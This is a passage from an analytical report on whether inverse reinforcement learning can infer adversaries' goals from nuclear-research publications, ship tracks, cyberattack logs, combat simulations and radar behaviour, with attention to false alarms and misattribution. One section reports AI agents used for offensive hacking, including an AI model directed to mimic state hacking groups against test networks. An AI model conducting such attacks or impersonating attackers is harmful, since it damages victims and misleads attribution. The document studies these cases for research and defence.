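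The 11 moves also don't correspond to a known length of time, because one move can take less than a year or as long as 15 years. The OPAL reactor first ran in August 2006, but the paper that served as the goal came out in 2008, so a warning could have arrived well before the paper and still come after the reactor had started.

### When the true goal is not on the list

The program could choose only among four of the 603 cells. If an author was heading for any of the other 599, it would still have named one of the four. The last step of the scoring makes this error hard to notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after an author's first move the OPAL cell has a probability of 0.4% and the other three candidates have 0.1% each. The author is then very unlikely to be heading for any of the four. But the program divides each probability by their total, 0.7%, which gives the OPAL cell a score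 of 57%.

An analyst who saw only the 57% could badly misread the evidence. One remedy is to also show the figures from before the division. Another is to add "none of these" to the list, but the program then needs a model of how scientists with no relevant goal usually move between topics, and a prior for that option, which would usually have to be large.

Lengthening the list of possible goals helps only up to a point, because a longer list is more likely to contain the true goal but also contains more goals that resemble each other. Thomas and colleagues made their task easier by choosing cells with different main topics. But an analyst might have to distinguish a reactor for medical isotopes from one for weapons plutonium, when the scientists behind both would publish on many of the same subjects. Thomas and colleagues say the effect of overlapping trajectories needs more research.

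PNNL's project description goes further than the published test. PNNL proposes to infer the goals of whole states from publications and patents, using a list of goals from subject experts and checking the results against expert feedback. The experts' list would probably be more useful than four cells from a grid, but it would contain only goals they had thought of, and a warning system is most valuable when it detects a goal that experts haven't considered. Moving from scientists to states would also make training data scarcer, since only about ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons.

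### Adding where Bayes' rule multiplies

In the vessel example, each loiter multiplied the odds that the ship was surveying the cable, so several weak pieces of evidence could combine into a strong case. Thomas and colleagues instead add the posteriors from separate moves, which makes the final score a kind of running average.

Multiplying the evidence from each move can give a very different result from adding it. In a hypothetical case, an author has two equally likely goals, A and B, and each of the author's first four moves is twice as probable under A. Multiplying gives odds of 16 to 1, so the probability of A is 94%. With addition, each move contributes two thirds to A and one third to B, so A's share stays at 67% however many such moves follow.

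Suppose the fifth move is 100 times more probable under B. Multiplying cuts the probability of A to 14%, but adding leaves A ahead at 54%. The added score responds slowly to new evidence, whether for or against a goal, so it isn't the probability that the author is pursuing that goal. This slow correction might partly explain why cell 582 led for so long with two of the authors, but the published results don't include the individual posteriors needed to check.

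Thomas and colleagues' formula would make the standard calculation simple. They measure evidence for a goal by dividing the probability of reaching it from the new cell by the probability of reaching it from the old one. If the program multiplied these ratios along the whole trajectory, the intermediate cells would cancel out, leaving the author's probability of reaching the goal from the current cell divided by their probability of reaching it from the starting cell.

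Both calculations assume that the author has one goal throughout, but a scientist's interests can change several times over 78 moves, and a government's policy can change too. Traditional IRL can't represent a change of goal partway through a trajectory, as Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*. They propose a small neural network that uses the agent's history to model when its intention switches.

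### Rare activities and false alarms

Even a detector with a good measured accuracy may produce mostly false alarms, because few of the people it monitors are doing anything of interest. Suppose it monitors 100,000 scientists, of whom 1 in 1,000 is working towards the activity. It catches 80% of those who are and wrongly flags 5% of those who aren't. (These rates are invented, since the PNNL study measured no false alarms.)

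- Of the 100 scientists pursuing the activity, it flags 80.
- Of the 99,900 who are not, it flags 4,995.
- Only 80 of the 5,075 alarms are right, or about 1.6%.

The detector is the same in every row of the next table, and only the proportion of people pursuing the activity changes.

| People pursuing the activity | Alarms that are right | False alarms for each correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 62 |
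| 1 in 100 | 14% | 6 |
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 0.6 |
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 0.06 |

US security agencies have met this problem before, in polygraph screening. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a group of 10,000 employees that includes 10 spies. If a test were set to catch eight of the spies, more than 199 of every 200 people it flagged would be innocent, even if it were more accurate than a polygraph is likely to be. The Council notes that the same applies to any test of similar accuracy. It also describes a weaker test. When half the people tested are guilty, about 81% of those this test flags are guilty, but when 1 in 1,000 is guilty, the figure falls to 0.4%.

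For half of the alarms to be right at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the hypothetical detector would have to flag no more than about 1 innocent scientist in 1,250. To be 95% confident that its false alarm rate was that low, researchers would need to run it on roughly 3,700 harmless cases without any false alarms.

A detector with many false alarms can still save work. The detector in the invented example narrows 100,000 people to about 5,000 while keeping 80 of the 100 who matter, so an analyst searching the shorter list would find them about 16 times as often. If a second, independent source with the same error rates also flagged someone, the probability that they matter would rise from 1.6% to about 20%. Papers and patents by the same scientist wouldn't count as independent, since both describe the same work.

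The researchers now propose something closer to this kind of sorting. In *Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications*, Thomas, Weems and colleagues (2024) present the OPAL case as a proof of concept and suggest that the method could help to prioritise activities for further investigation. An alarm would then be a reason to look more closely. The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows, since reading someone's papers for an hour is very different from questioning them or refusing them a visa. The National Research Council adds that a screening programme can also create a false sense of security about the people who pass.

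### Ships

IRL researchers have much more data on ships than on scientists, because many vessels regularly broadcast their identity, position and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Anneken, Markgraf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning of utility functions for the behaviour analysis in maritime surveillance tasks*, used AIS data to estimate the preferences of cargo ships and fishing boats, hoping to help operators spot suspicious activity such as illegal fishing. They chose IRL because operators need to understand why a program has flagged a ship, and because having experts write each ship type's preferences by hand is slow and expensive.

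False alarms are a problem here too. *Anomaliedetektion in räumlich-zeitlichen Datensätzen* (Anneken, 2023), a doctoral thesis on detecting unusual behaviour at sea, found that programs using only position and movement misclassified far too many cases for real use. Simulating how ships behave in context gave better results. The thesis also describes live trials with coast guards to evaluate models of specific scenarios that the users had helped to design.

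More recent studies show how easily an ordinary circumstance can look like a preference. In *Inverse Control Constrained Optimization of Vessel Speed Decisions Under Environmental Risk*, Pant, Fernandez and Sahoo (2026) analysed about 14.3 million AIS records from 523 vessels in the US Arctic, using a method closely related to IRL. They assumed that a crew chooses its speed by balancing three aims: staying near the usual speed for the conditions, avoiding risk from ice, and avoiding risk to whales. They estimated the weight of each aim from the data.

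If a crew slows down for a fourth reason, the model can only attribute the change to the three it has, which is the closed-list problem again. The results also show a strong influence of ice on the speed of vessels whose reported status was "aground". The model assigned weights to these vessels' choice of speed, although a ship that has run aground isn't choosing its speed.

*Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether ships have hidden preferences of their own. The study used 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. It divided the sea into hexagonal cells about 7 km wide and compared three models that predicted which neighbouring cell a ship would enter next. The first model used the same reward for all ships, a weighted sum of features. The second used a more flexible shared reward. The third added a hidden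 profile for each ship, inferred from three of its other voyages.

On 41 ships that none of the models had seen, the simple reward typically gave the ship's actual next move a probability of about 17%, compared with 15% for a random choice. The flexible shared reward raised this to about 23%, and adding individual profiles lowered it to 20%. A neural network that imitated sequences of moves without inferring a reward reached 44%. An analyst who only wants to predict a ship's next move would do better with imitation.

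Each model had the ship's destination as an input, so the study didn't test whether IRL could infer it. The researchers also used the learned rewards to generate whole routes between a known start and destination. The simple reward was the worst at predicting single moves but produced the most realistic routes, although these never stopped at the destination. The flexible rewards produced routes 12 to 14 times too long. Accurate prediction of the next move is therefore weak evidence that a model can reproduce a whole voyage, even when it is given the destination.

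Most of the apparent differences between ships, which were mainly in speed, disappeared when Vaidheeswaran and colleagues compared voyages on the same routes. When a ship seemed slow by nature, its owner had usually assigned it a slow route, often through ice. The hidden profiles mostly repeated facts already in the ship register.

They recommend making this comparison before adding hidden preferences to a model. An analyst would therefore compare a suspicious ship with others on the same route and in the same ice before looking for a motive. Any remaining difference would be worth investigating, but Vaidheeswaran and colleagues caution that a track records what a ship did, not what its operator intended.

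## Can it recognise an opponent by preferences?

When someone breaks into a government network, investigators try to work out who did it, a task called attribution. The intruder's network addresses and files are the easiest clues, but attackers can replace these quickly. Many investigators therefore also look at habits, such as the techniques and software a group tends to use.

These habits often don't distinguish one group from another. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025), in *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, examined ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques and the groups that use them, and Malpedia, a larger database of groups and malicious software. Only 34% of the 152 groups in ATT&CK had a technique that no other group used. Even after the researchers combined both databases and added details from thousands of threat reports, 64% of groups had no unique technique, program or exploited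 weakness.

Shinde and Doshi hope that preferences will work better because, they argue, attackers' tools and techniques change constantly while their preferences are more stable. This is plausible, since an intelligence service can rent a new server in an afternoon but won't stop caring about secrecy that quickly. If preferences last, the weights IRL infers from an attack could serve as a signature, linking attacks that have no tools in common.

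### From computer logs to preferences

The raw material is the audit log, in which an operating system records events such as a program opening a file or sending data over the network. Shinde and Doshi's program turns this log into a provenance graph. Each point in the graph is a process, a file or a network connection, and each link shows that one of them affected another at a certain time. The program then works through three steps:

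1. It isolates the attack. Starting from something investigators already know to be malicious, such as a file, it follows the links backwards to find how the intruder got in, then forwards to find everything the intruder affected.
2. It names the attacker's actions by matching Shinde and Doshi's templates to parts of the graph. For example, if a process under the attacker's control creates a file, the program records that the attacker downloaded a tool. This matching works even when hours of unrelated activity separate the events in the log.
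3. It uses Bayesian IRL to find the most probable weights on six features, given the resulting trajectory.

Almost everything depends on how the features relate to the actions:

| Feature | Intended meaning | Action that counts towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Discoverability | Leaving evidence | Downloading a tool |
| Attributability | Helping investigators identify the group | Contacting a control server |
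| Sophistication | Using advanced methods | Breaking in with full administrator privileges |
| Impact | Causing severe consequences | Gaining higher privileges once inside |
| Evasion | Erasing evidence | Deleting files and other traces |
| Duration | Staying in the system | Copying data out |

Each feature therefore represents a broad motive with a single kind of action.

### Six staged attacks

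Shinde and Doshi tested the program on data from Transparent Computing, a DARPA research programme. Keromytis (2018) explains in *DARPA Transparent Computing Program Data Release* that a team playing the attackers broke into test computers in April 2018, working roughly nine to five on weekdays so that the defenders could be at their desks. Shinde and Doshi analysed six of these attacks, which contained 7, 11, 12, 17, 18 and 55 actions.

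The researchers had no independent record of the attackers' preferences, so they ran a second IRL method on the same trajectories and compared how the two methods ranked the six features. A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.94 for four attacks, 0.82 for the fifth and 0.77 for the sixth. The sixth was not statistically significant at the 5% level. With six features, a correlation of 0.94 means that the methods disagreed only about the order of one neighbouring pair.

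This close agreement isn't evidence of accuracy, because both methods received the same actions and used the same features. If the program mislabelled an action or a feature misrepresented a motive, both results would contain the same error.

Shinde and Doshi also checked whether the learned weights could reproduce the attacks. They simulated 1,000 trajectories for each attack and compared their value with that of the real attack. For the main method, the average gap ranged from 1.2 to 4.4, which they regard as low, although the standard deviations were often about as large as the gaps. A small gap shows that the weights fit the behaviour, but quite different rewards might fit it too, as with the vessel.

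The last check looks the most impressive. For each attack, Shinde and Doshi list "ground truth" features based on a short storyline taken from the logs and DARPA's reports. In five of the six attacks, the features IRL ranked highest were exactly those listed. In the sixth, IRL also ranked evasion highly.

However, the ground truth comes from the same actions as the weights. If the storyline includes contact with a control server, the ground-truth list includes attributability, and if the attacker gained higher privileges, it includes impact. A checklist of the actions in each attack would have given much the same answer without IRL. The one mismatch seems to be an error in the list, which omits evasion even though that attacker deleted evidence. The lists for the other two attacks with a deletion step include it. Shinde and Doshi never compared the weights with the red team's instructions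 or asked its members what they had been trying to do.

### Means mistaken for ends

IRL put attributability in the top group for all six attacks, probably because intruders usually have to contact a control server to direct an attack from outside, and the server's address may help investigators identify them. Taken literally, the result means that every attacker strongly preferred to be identifiable, but being identifiable was more likely a side effect of the attack than its purpose.

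Shinde and Doshi say a stealthy attacker might rank evasion first, attributability fifth and discoverability last. Their own features would make this ranking hard to obtain, because contacting a server and downloading a tool are the two actions that count towards attributability and discoverability, even when a very careful spy takes them.

IRL can in principle separate means from ends, because Q includes the later rewards that an action makes possible. Suppose an intruder dislikes contacting its server (a reward of −0.1) but has to do so before stealing data worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, contacting the server has a Q of −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8. Leaving the system has a Q of 0, so the intruder will usually make contact despite disliking it.

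If the model doesn't include the theft, or investigators cut the intruder off before it happens, the program can explain the contact only by giving it a reward of its own. Matching the same Q then takes a reward of 0.8, so a mild dislike appears as a strong preference. None of the six attacks in the DARPA data included data theft, so if theft was ever the reason for contacting a server, the program could not have learned that.

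Other features have similar problems. The attack with 55 actions was by far the longest, but it received a low weight on duration because only copying data out counts towards that feature. The one attack that scored well on sophistication began with a web application that was already running with elevated privileges. The victim's careless setup may explain that score just as well as a preference for advanced methods on the attacker's part.

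Bad luck can also look like a preference. In the 55-action attack, the intruder downloaded eight files during failed attempts to insert code into running programs. Shinde and Doshi acknowledge that the test computers sometimes crashed during such attempts. Each new download counts towards discoverability, even if the attacker would much rather have succeeded the first time.

Better features would compare different ways of achieving the same goal. For example, an attacker might be able to use either a new server or one that investigators have already linked to it. Choosing the old server when a new one would cost almost nothing suggests that the attacker doesn't much mind being identified. Contacting a server at all is weak evidence either way, because the attacker may have had no alternative.

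### Is the signature lasting or unique?

Shinde and Doshi say that the inferred preferences could "potentially serve as unique behavioral signatures", but they don't try to match a new attack to a known attacker. Testing this would require several attacks by each of several groups, using different tools against different targets. A program would learn the weights from some of the attacks and then try to identify who carried out the rest.

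The DARPA data can't support this test. Keromytis describes a single team that imitated both new and existing groups, so the six attacks did not come from six independent attackers.

Shinde and Doshi's appendix does allow a rough check. Three of the attacks contacted two of the same control-server addresses, which an investigator would usually take as a sign of a common operator. But their top-ranked features differed:

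- attributability and discoverability in the first
- the same two plus impact and evasion in the second
- the same two plus impact in the third

The second attack had the same top group as an attack on a different computer, though the two shared no listed address. This is only a hint, since one team staged everything, but it is not the pattern one would expect from a lasting, unique signature.

There may also be too few possible signatures. If investigators record only whether each of the six features ranks high or low, there are 64 combinations, fewer than the 152 groups in ATT&CK. Exact weights could distinguish more groups, but a dozen actions won't determine the weights very precisely.

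Other kinds of fingerprint have performed poorly in a more direct test. In *ARCANE*, Weinberg (2026) simulated 12 campaigns by each of eight state-backed groups and summarised each campaign with 24 measurements, such as its tools, network routes and time zone. A program combined evidence from earlier campaigns to identify the group behind each new one. It was right 31% of the time, compared with 43% for a simpler method that used each group's average profile and 12.5% for random guessing.

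Giving Weinberg's program more past campaigns didn't help, because different groups looked too much alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, campaigns by the same group had an average similarity of 0.85, and campaigns by different groups 0.80. The groups were simulated and the fingerprints didn't use IRL, so preferences inferred by IRL might work better. But they would also have to distinguish groups that want similar things, such as two intelligence services that both want to steal secrets unnoticed.

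### Recognising a strategy in a combat game

Older research tested whether learned rewards help to classify behaviour the program hasn't seen. In *Behavior Pattern Recognition using A New Representation Model*, Qiao and Beling (2013) used rewards to group agents in two toy problems, navigation and deciding when to stop searching. Beling and others later applied the idea to simulated combat, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research.

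For *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification* (2021), Rucker, Adams and colleagues ran 36 matches between a red force of 12 soldiers and a blue force of 11, all controlled by a game's built-in AI. Red always attacked head-on. Blue had orders to assault in 12 matches, attack from the flank in 13 and fall back in 11. The matches took place on a flat, open field of 340 by 340 metres, and the game recorded every soldier's position and health every three seconds.

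Rucker and colleagues extended Abbeel and Ng's method of matching the features an agent accumulates. They described a soldier's situation by the distances to the nearest and farthest soldiers on each side and the angles between the forces, then learned one reward function per match. They trained a classifier on 35 matches, used it to predict blue's strategy in the remaining one, and repeated this for every match.

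The classifier was right in 26 of 36 matches (72%) when it used the learned rewards, and in 22 (61%) when it used summaries of the behaviour. Always answering "flank" would have scored 36%. Both versions therefore learned something useful, but the four-match difference between them could easily be due to chance.

The classifier often confused flanking with assaulting. It also confused flanking with falling back in four matches where the forces started very close together. Many soldiers died early in those matches, leaving the AI little time to follow any strategy. Short cyber attacks may be hard to classify for the same reason, since an attacker interrupted after seven actions has had few chances to show a preference.

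Unlike Shinde and Doshi, Rucker and colleagues had a true answer that didn't come from the observed actions, because they had assigned blue's strategy themselves. Their result also suggests a problem for attribution. The same AI controlled blue in every match, and the rewards varied with its instructions, so the classifier was recognising blue's orders for the match rather than who was carrying them out. A hacking unit might likewise spy one month and sabotage the next. Its inferred preferences could then help an analyst work out what it was doing, but they would be a poor guide to its identity.

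### When a shared AI tool makes the choices

Attackers now also delegate many of their choices to software. In ARTEX, an open-source program released in July 2026, an operator sets a goal and AI agents plan and carry out the attack. Microsoft has observed six groups using it, including Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that spied on US telecommunications companies, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, reports many incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations.

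By default, ARTEX does nothing to hide its activity, so Shinde and Doshi's method might assign a low evasion weight to any group that uses the default settings, however much its members care about secrecy. A group that chooses ARTEX is presumably willing to accept some noise in return for speed, but six groups have made that choice, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) show how much one AI model can blur the differences between attackers. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the profiles of five Russian, Chinese and North Korean groups and had it attack two test networks, in 20 runs overall. In every run, the model began by scanning the network, looking for available services and guessing passwords. Behaviour specific to a group appeared only later, in runs where the model got deep into the network. Some of these groups are known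 for concealment, but Balassone and colleagues saw no run in which the model disguised its traffic or encrypted its communications with a control server.

In the ten runs on the less well-protected network, 55 to 80% of the techniques the model used appeared in the official profile of its assigned group. Balassone and colleagues argue that investigators could plausibly mistake these attacks for the work of the real groups. However, the percentages don't show that the attacks matched only one group, because many techniques are common to dozens of profiles. For example, Saha and colleagues found 76 groups that download tools to a victim's computer, the action that Shinde and Doshi count as discoverability. All 20 runs used the same model and supporting software, so attackers with different AI systems may be easier to tell apart.

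### Acting on the wrong name

A signature could be fairly reliable and still point to the wrong group. In an invented example, a signature appears in 80% of one group's attacks and in 20% of the attacks by each of 19 others. If all 20 groups are equally likely suspects, the probability that the first group carried out an attack with that signature is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 19 × 0.2), or about 17%. If other evidence has already narrowed the suspects to that group and one other, the probability is 80%. Preferences may therefore be more useful for choosing between two suspects than for picking one out of many.

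Balassone and colleagues note that governments rely on attribution for sanctions, indictments and diplomatic responses. A government that blames the wrong country might sanction it, charge its officials or attack its networks in retaliation. The accused country, knowing it was innocent, might conclude that the accusation was a pretext, and the real attacker could carry on.

Investigators are making such judgements now. In early December 2026, US officials said that China-linked hackers had most likely breached government systems, including networks used by the FBI and CIA (Hindustan Times, *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*). The intruders used ARTEX, which anyone can download, so finding it in the logs does little to narrow the list of suspects.

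Inferred preferences may be more helpful for defence, where the attacker's name often doesn't matter. In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) studied attackers who tamper with the data a machine-learning model receives. They proved that different attackers can produce identical attacks, so a defender may not be able to tell from the attack alone who was responsible. Even so, defences based on the inferred attacker gave about 90 to 100% of the improvement that knowing the true attacker would have given.

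In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained a program to defend a test network of eight computers against two types of scripted attacker. One withdraws at the first sign of a trap, while the other keeps going if the target seems valuable enough. The program estimates which type it is facing and uses that estimate to decide, for instance, whether to set up a decoy or cut a computer off from the network. Its losses were about half those of two standard learning methods. A mistake here might waste a decoy or disconnect some users for a few minutes, which is much easier to correct than a government's public accusation.

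## Can it read radars and moving forces in real time?

A radar has to transmit to do its job, which makes it easier to observe than scientists, who may publish only a few papers a year, or hackers, who try not to be seen. Some modern radars, called cognitive radars, also suit IRL unusually well. They adjust their signal, their beam and the time they spend on each target according to what they have just detected. Engineers design them to do this well by some measure, such as how precisely they locate a target for the power they use, so IRL has an actual objective to find. They also make choices quickly. A radar that sends a pulse every 200 microseconds and updates its settings after every 20 pulses makes 250 choices a second.

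An observer can also run experiments on a radar, and can repeat them far more often than on a weapons programme. A drone operator can make the drone turn or accelerate, record how the radar responds, and try something else a few seconds later.

### Is the radar optimising anything?

Most IRL methods assume that the agent has a goal. In *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2019) showed how to test that assumption for a radar. They used revealed preference, a theory from economics. Given the prices and a shopper's purchases, an economist checks whether one utility function (the economist's term for a reward function) could explain all the purchases.

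The test examines how a radar divides its effort among the observer's drones. It assumes a fixed limit on the radar's total weighted effort, and the way each drone flies sets its weight. In one version, the weight is how precisely the radar can already predict the drone's movement, so the same effort counts less toward the limit when the drone swerves a lot than when it flies straight. Each drone carries a receiver that estimates how much of the radar's time it is getting.

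Suppose a radar with a budget of 1 is watching drones A and B. At first, a unit of effort costs 1 on A and 0.5 on B. The drones then swap flying styles, so the costs become 0.5 on A and 1 on B. The table gives the cost of four possible choices, where (1, 0) means one unit of effort on A and none on B.

| Choice | Cost at prices (1, 0.5) | Cost at prices (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
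| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 |

If the radar chooses (1, 0) and then (0, 1), no single increasing utility function can explain both choices. At the first prices, it spends its whole budget on (1, 0), although (0, 1) would cost half as much. If extra effort always adds utility, (1, 0) must therefore have a higher utility than (0, 1). At the second prices, the same reasoning gives the opposite ranking.

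Choosing (0, 2) and then (2, 0) causes no such problem, because each choice was over budget when the radar made the other. A radar that maximized total effort would behave this way, putting all its effort into the drone where each unit used less of the budget.

The economist Sydney Afriat extended this check to any number of observations. In words, an agent's choices must never form a loop in which it prefers each one to the next and the last to the first. As inequalities, the observer looks for a number u for each choice and a positive number λ for each observation, such that for every pair of observations k and s:

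u(s) − u(k) ≤ λ(k) × (cost of choice s at prices k − cost of choice k at prices k)

Here u is how much the agent values a choice and λ is how much it would value a slightly larger budget. Afriat proved that these numbers exist exactly when some increasing utility function explains all the choices. For (1, 0) then (0, 1), the inequalities are:

- u(2) − u(1) ≤ −0.5 × λ(1)
- u(1) − u(2) ≤ −0.5 × λ(2)

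Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.5 × (λ(1) + λ(2)), which is impossible when both λ values are positive. For (0, 2) then (2, 0), the right-hand sides become λ(1) and λ(2), so setting both u values to 0 and both λ values to 1 satisfies both inequalities. A computer can check hundreds of observations the same way with linear programming.

Passing the test doesn't reveal which utility function the radar has. The choices (0, 2) and (2, 0) also fit a radar that gets slightly diminishing returns from each drone, and one that prefers to concentrate on a single target. If both prices were 1, the first would split its effort evenly and the second would put it all on one drone. More observations can rule out some candidates, but Krishnamurthy points out that a utility function fits equally well after any rescaling that keeps the order of the radar's preferences. He therefore prefers to keep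 the whole set of candidates and predict a range of responses.

### When the measurements are noisy

The test worked well in simulation with perfect measurements. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested simulated radars under 50 different conditions. Radars using any of three utility functions passed, while a radar that responded at random failed with high probability.

Measurement errors can make a consistent radar look inconsistent. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore calculate how much they would have to relax Afriat's inequalities to make them solvable. They reject the hypothesis that the radar is optimising only if noise alone would rarely require that much relaxation. In their simulations, they cap the risk of wrongly rejecting this hypothesis at 5%.

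This makes the test lenient, so noisy data tend to produce a pass. In a simulation with three targets and 20 observations, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, or a tenth of the radar's time. The results for an optimising radar and a random one were almost identical, so a pass under those conditions is very weak evidence that a radar is optimising.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues cut the share of random radars that passed from 100% to about 20% by searching for the most revealing set of prices. However, the search took 200 rounds of trials with simulated radars known to be responding at random. An operator would have to do this before the mission, and the best manoeuvres against a simulated radar may not be the best against a real one. The researchers also couldn't analyse the case where the radar and the drones mismeasure each other, as one would expect in combat. And they assume that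 the radar isn't responding badly on purpose to confuse the observer.

### One radar with several jobs

A radar may search for new targets one moment and track a known one the next. If the two jobs call for different trade-offs, a single reward function can't describe both. *Deep Multi-Intentional Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Multi-Function Radar Inverse Cognition* (Feng, Jiang and Tang, 2024) tried to infer several reward functions at once and work out which one produced each sequence of radar behavior.

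Their simulated radar measured a moving target while avoiding interference from a jammer. It could transmit on any unbroken run of five channels at one of ten power levels, which makes 150 possible actions. Its reward combined signal quality, bandwidth and transmitting power, with different weights for three tasks:

| Task | Weight on signal quality | Weight on bandwidth | Penalty on power |
|---|---|---|---|
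| Tracking a target | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Avoiding detection | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Identifying a target | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Feng and colleagues mixed 1,000 unlabeled trajectories from each task. Their program sorted the trajectories into tentative groups, learned a reward function for each group with a neural network, and used the rewards to improve the grouping. It repeated these steps until the groups stabilized.

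The final groups matched the true tasks with a score of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. A standard clustering method that ignored rewards scored 0.37. The learned rewards predicted the radar's actions with an error rate of 5.2%, compared with about 70% when the program could use only one reward function for all three tasks. Assuming a single objective can therefore make predictions much less accurate, even when the radar is always optimising something.

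These results depended on having enough accurate data. In tests with a single task, errors fell sharply as the number of trajectories rose from 10 to 600, and performance got worse as more of the radar's actions were misread. The method handled misread actions best with a rationality parameter of 0.5, probably because a model that allows for some poor choices is less affected by mistakes in the record.

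The radar also performed only one task in each trajectory. A real observer would receive a continuous stream of pulses and have to work out when the task had changed. Feng and colleagues analysed all the trajectories together afterwards, so their study doesn't show how soon a program could recognise a new task.

### Updating after every observation

Ghanem and colleagues designed Recursive Deep IRL to learn while the agent is still acting. It works like a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object. The filter predicts where the object will be, compares the prediction with the next measurement, and corrects its estimate by an amount that depends on how certain the estimate already was.

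Recursive Deep IRL makes similar corrections to the parameters of a neural network that assigns each situation a cost (a reward with the sign reversed). For each new observation, the program:

1. simulates what an agent would do under the current estimate of the costs
2. adjusts the parameters to make the observed behaviour cheaper relative to the simulated behaviour
3. updates the simulated agent's policy to suit the new costs.

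The adjustment follows this rule:

new parameters = old parameters − P × (slope of observed cost − slope of simulated cost)

The slope is how quickly the cost changes as a parameter changes, and P controls the size of the correction. Suppose the cost is a single parameter w multiplied by a pursuer's distance from its target. If the real pursuer is 2 km away, the simulated one is 5 km away and P is 0.01, then w rises by 0.01 × (5 − 2) = 0.03. Distance now adds more to the cost, so the simulated pursuer will stay closer next time. The program recalculates P after each observation and doesn't need to store earlier observations.

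Ghanem and colleagues compared their program with five other methods on simulated control tasks. Each method learned from one expert trajectory, which showed the expert's movements but not its control inputs. The scores below are averages over 12 runs, and a score of 1 means matching the expert.

| Task | Recursive Deep IRL | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.99 | 0.95 |
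| Driving a weak car up a hill | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Making a model cheetah run | 0.50 | −0.23 |
| Hopping on one leg | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The scores average performance over all of training, so they favour methods that learn quickly. A slower method that eventually matched the expert could still have a low score. Ghanem and colleagues also adapted the other methods to learn from one observation at a time. The best of them then scored 0.14 on the cheetah task, an improvement but still well below 0.50. The change made the other methods worse on the pole task.

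In a more military test, Ghanem and colleagues simulated a radar chasing a target through three-dimensional space. The radar's reward measured how precisely it could locate the target, and the target tried to learn that reward from the radar's movements. They then had a radar follow the learned reward and scored it on the true one. Over five runs, the radar averaged 925 with the reward learned by Recursive Deep IRL and 423 with the reward learned by the next best method.

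This is a clear lead, but the radar controlled only its acceleration and turning, so the task was closer to predicting a pursuing vehicle's movement than to reading a radar's signals. The designers had also built in the assumption that only the relative position of radar and target mattered. The test didn't measure whether learning the reward would help the target get away.

Learning from one observation at a time also doesn't guarantee that the program can keep up. In the pole task, an episode of 150 steps, representing 3 seconds of motion, took about 30 seconds on a powerful graphics processor. The radar task required much less simulation per step and ran on an ordinary processor, so it may have been considerably faster. Larger networks would be a problem because P grows with the square of the number of parameters. The radar network has about 640 parameters, so P has about 410,000 entries.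 With ten times as many parameters, P would have about 41 million.

### Are the drones working together?

A commander facing several drones may need to know whether they are acting as a group. *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2025) extends Afriat's test to this question. It treats drones as coordinating if their joint behaviour is Pareto-optimal, meaning no drone could do better without another doing worse. A single observation can't show coordination, because some set of objectives will always explain it. The radar therefore has to vary its signals so that the test can check whether the same set of objectives explains all the drones' responses.

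A second paper by Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, adapts the test to noisy radar measurements. It also estimates each drone's objective in a way that limits the worst error the noise could cause, and illustrates both steps with simulated drones.

The test for coordination is easy to pass. When the radar can observe each drone separately, the first paper's condition requires only that every drone pass Afriat's test, and it doesn't link one drone's choices to another's. Drones that never communicated would also pass if each optimised its own objective, so a commander who took a pass as proof of a coordinated attack could be badly wrong.

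### From simulation to an engagement

A real observer would have less information than these programs had. A radar responds to its own estimate of where a target is, which the observer can't see. Feng and colleagues describe this problem but leave it to future research. Gaps in the data may also bias the results. A receiver on a drone picks up a radar best when the beam points at it, so an observer relying on that receiver could easily overestimate the priority the radar gives that drone.

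The observer may not know what the opponent's equipment can do, either. Recursive Deep IRL has to simulate the pursuer, so it needs a model of how the pursuer moves. If the real pursuer turns more slowly than the model assumes, a wide turn could look like reluctance to attack. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) addresses this by treating both the goal and the way the agent moves as unknown.

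Sometimes the opponent's aim is obvious but its capability is unknown. *Inferring Turn-Rate-Limited Engagement Zones with Sacrificial Agents for Safe Trajectory Planning* (2026) proposes sending expendable aircraft towards a pursuer and recording which ones it intercepts. The program finds several sets of pursuer characteristics that fit the results and uses them to estimate where the pursuer is likely to intercept an aircraft. For a pilot choosing a route, this could be more useful than any estimate of what the pursuer wants.

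Objectives can also change during an engagement. Recursive Deep IRL adds a small constant to P at every step so that it keeps responding to new data, but Ghanem and colleagues didn't test it on an agent that changed its goal. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied changing priorities in *Inverse-Reinforcement Learning Enabled Digital Twin for Intent-based Drone Networks*, but their IRL program was helping a drone on its own side. In their simulation, the program ran remotely, with an unreliable connection to the drone, and suggested better routes for providing civilian wireless coverage. As conditions changed, the program's performance fell about 85% less than that of ordinary reinforcement learning on board the drone.

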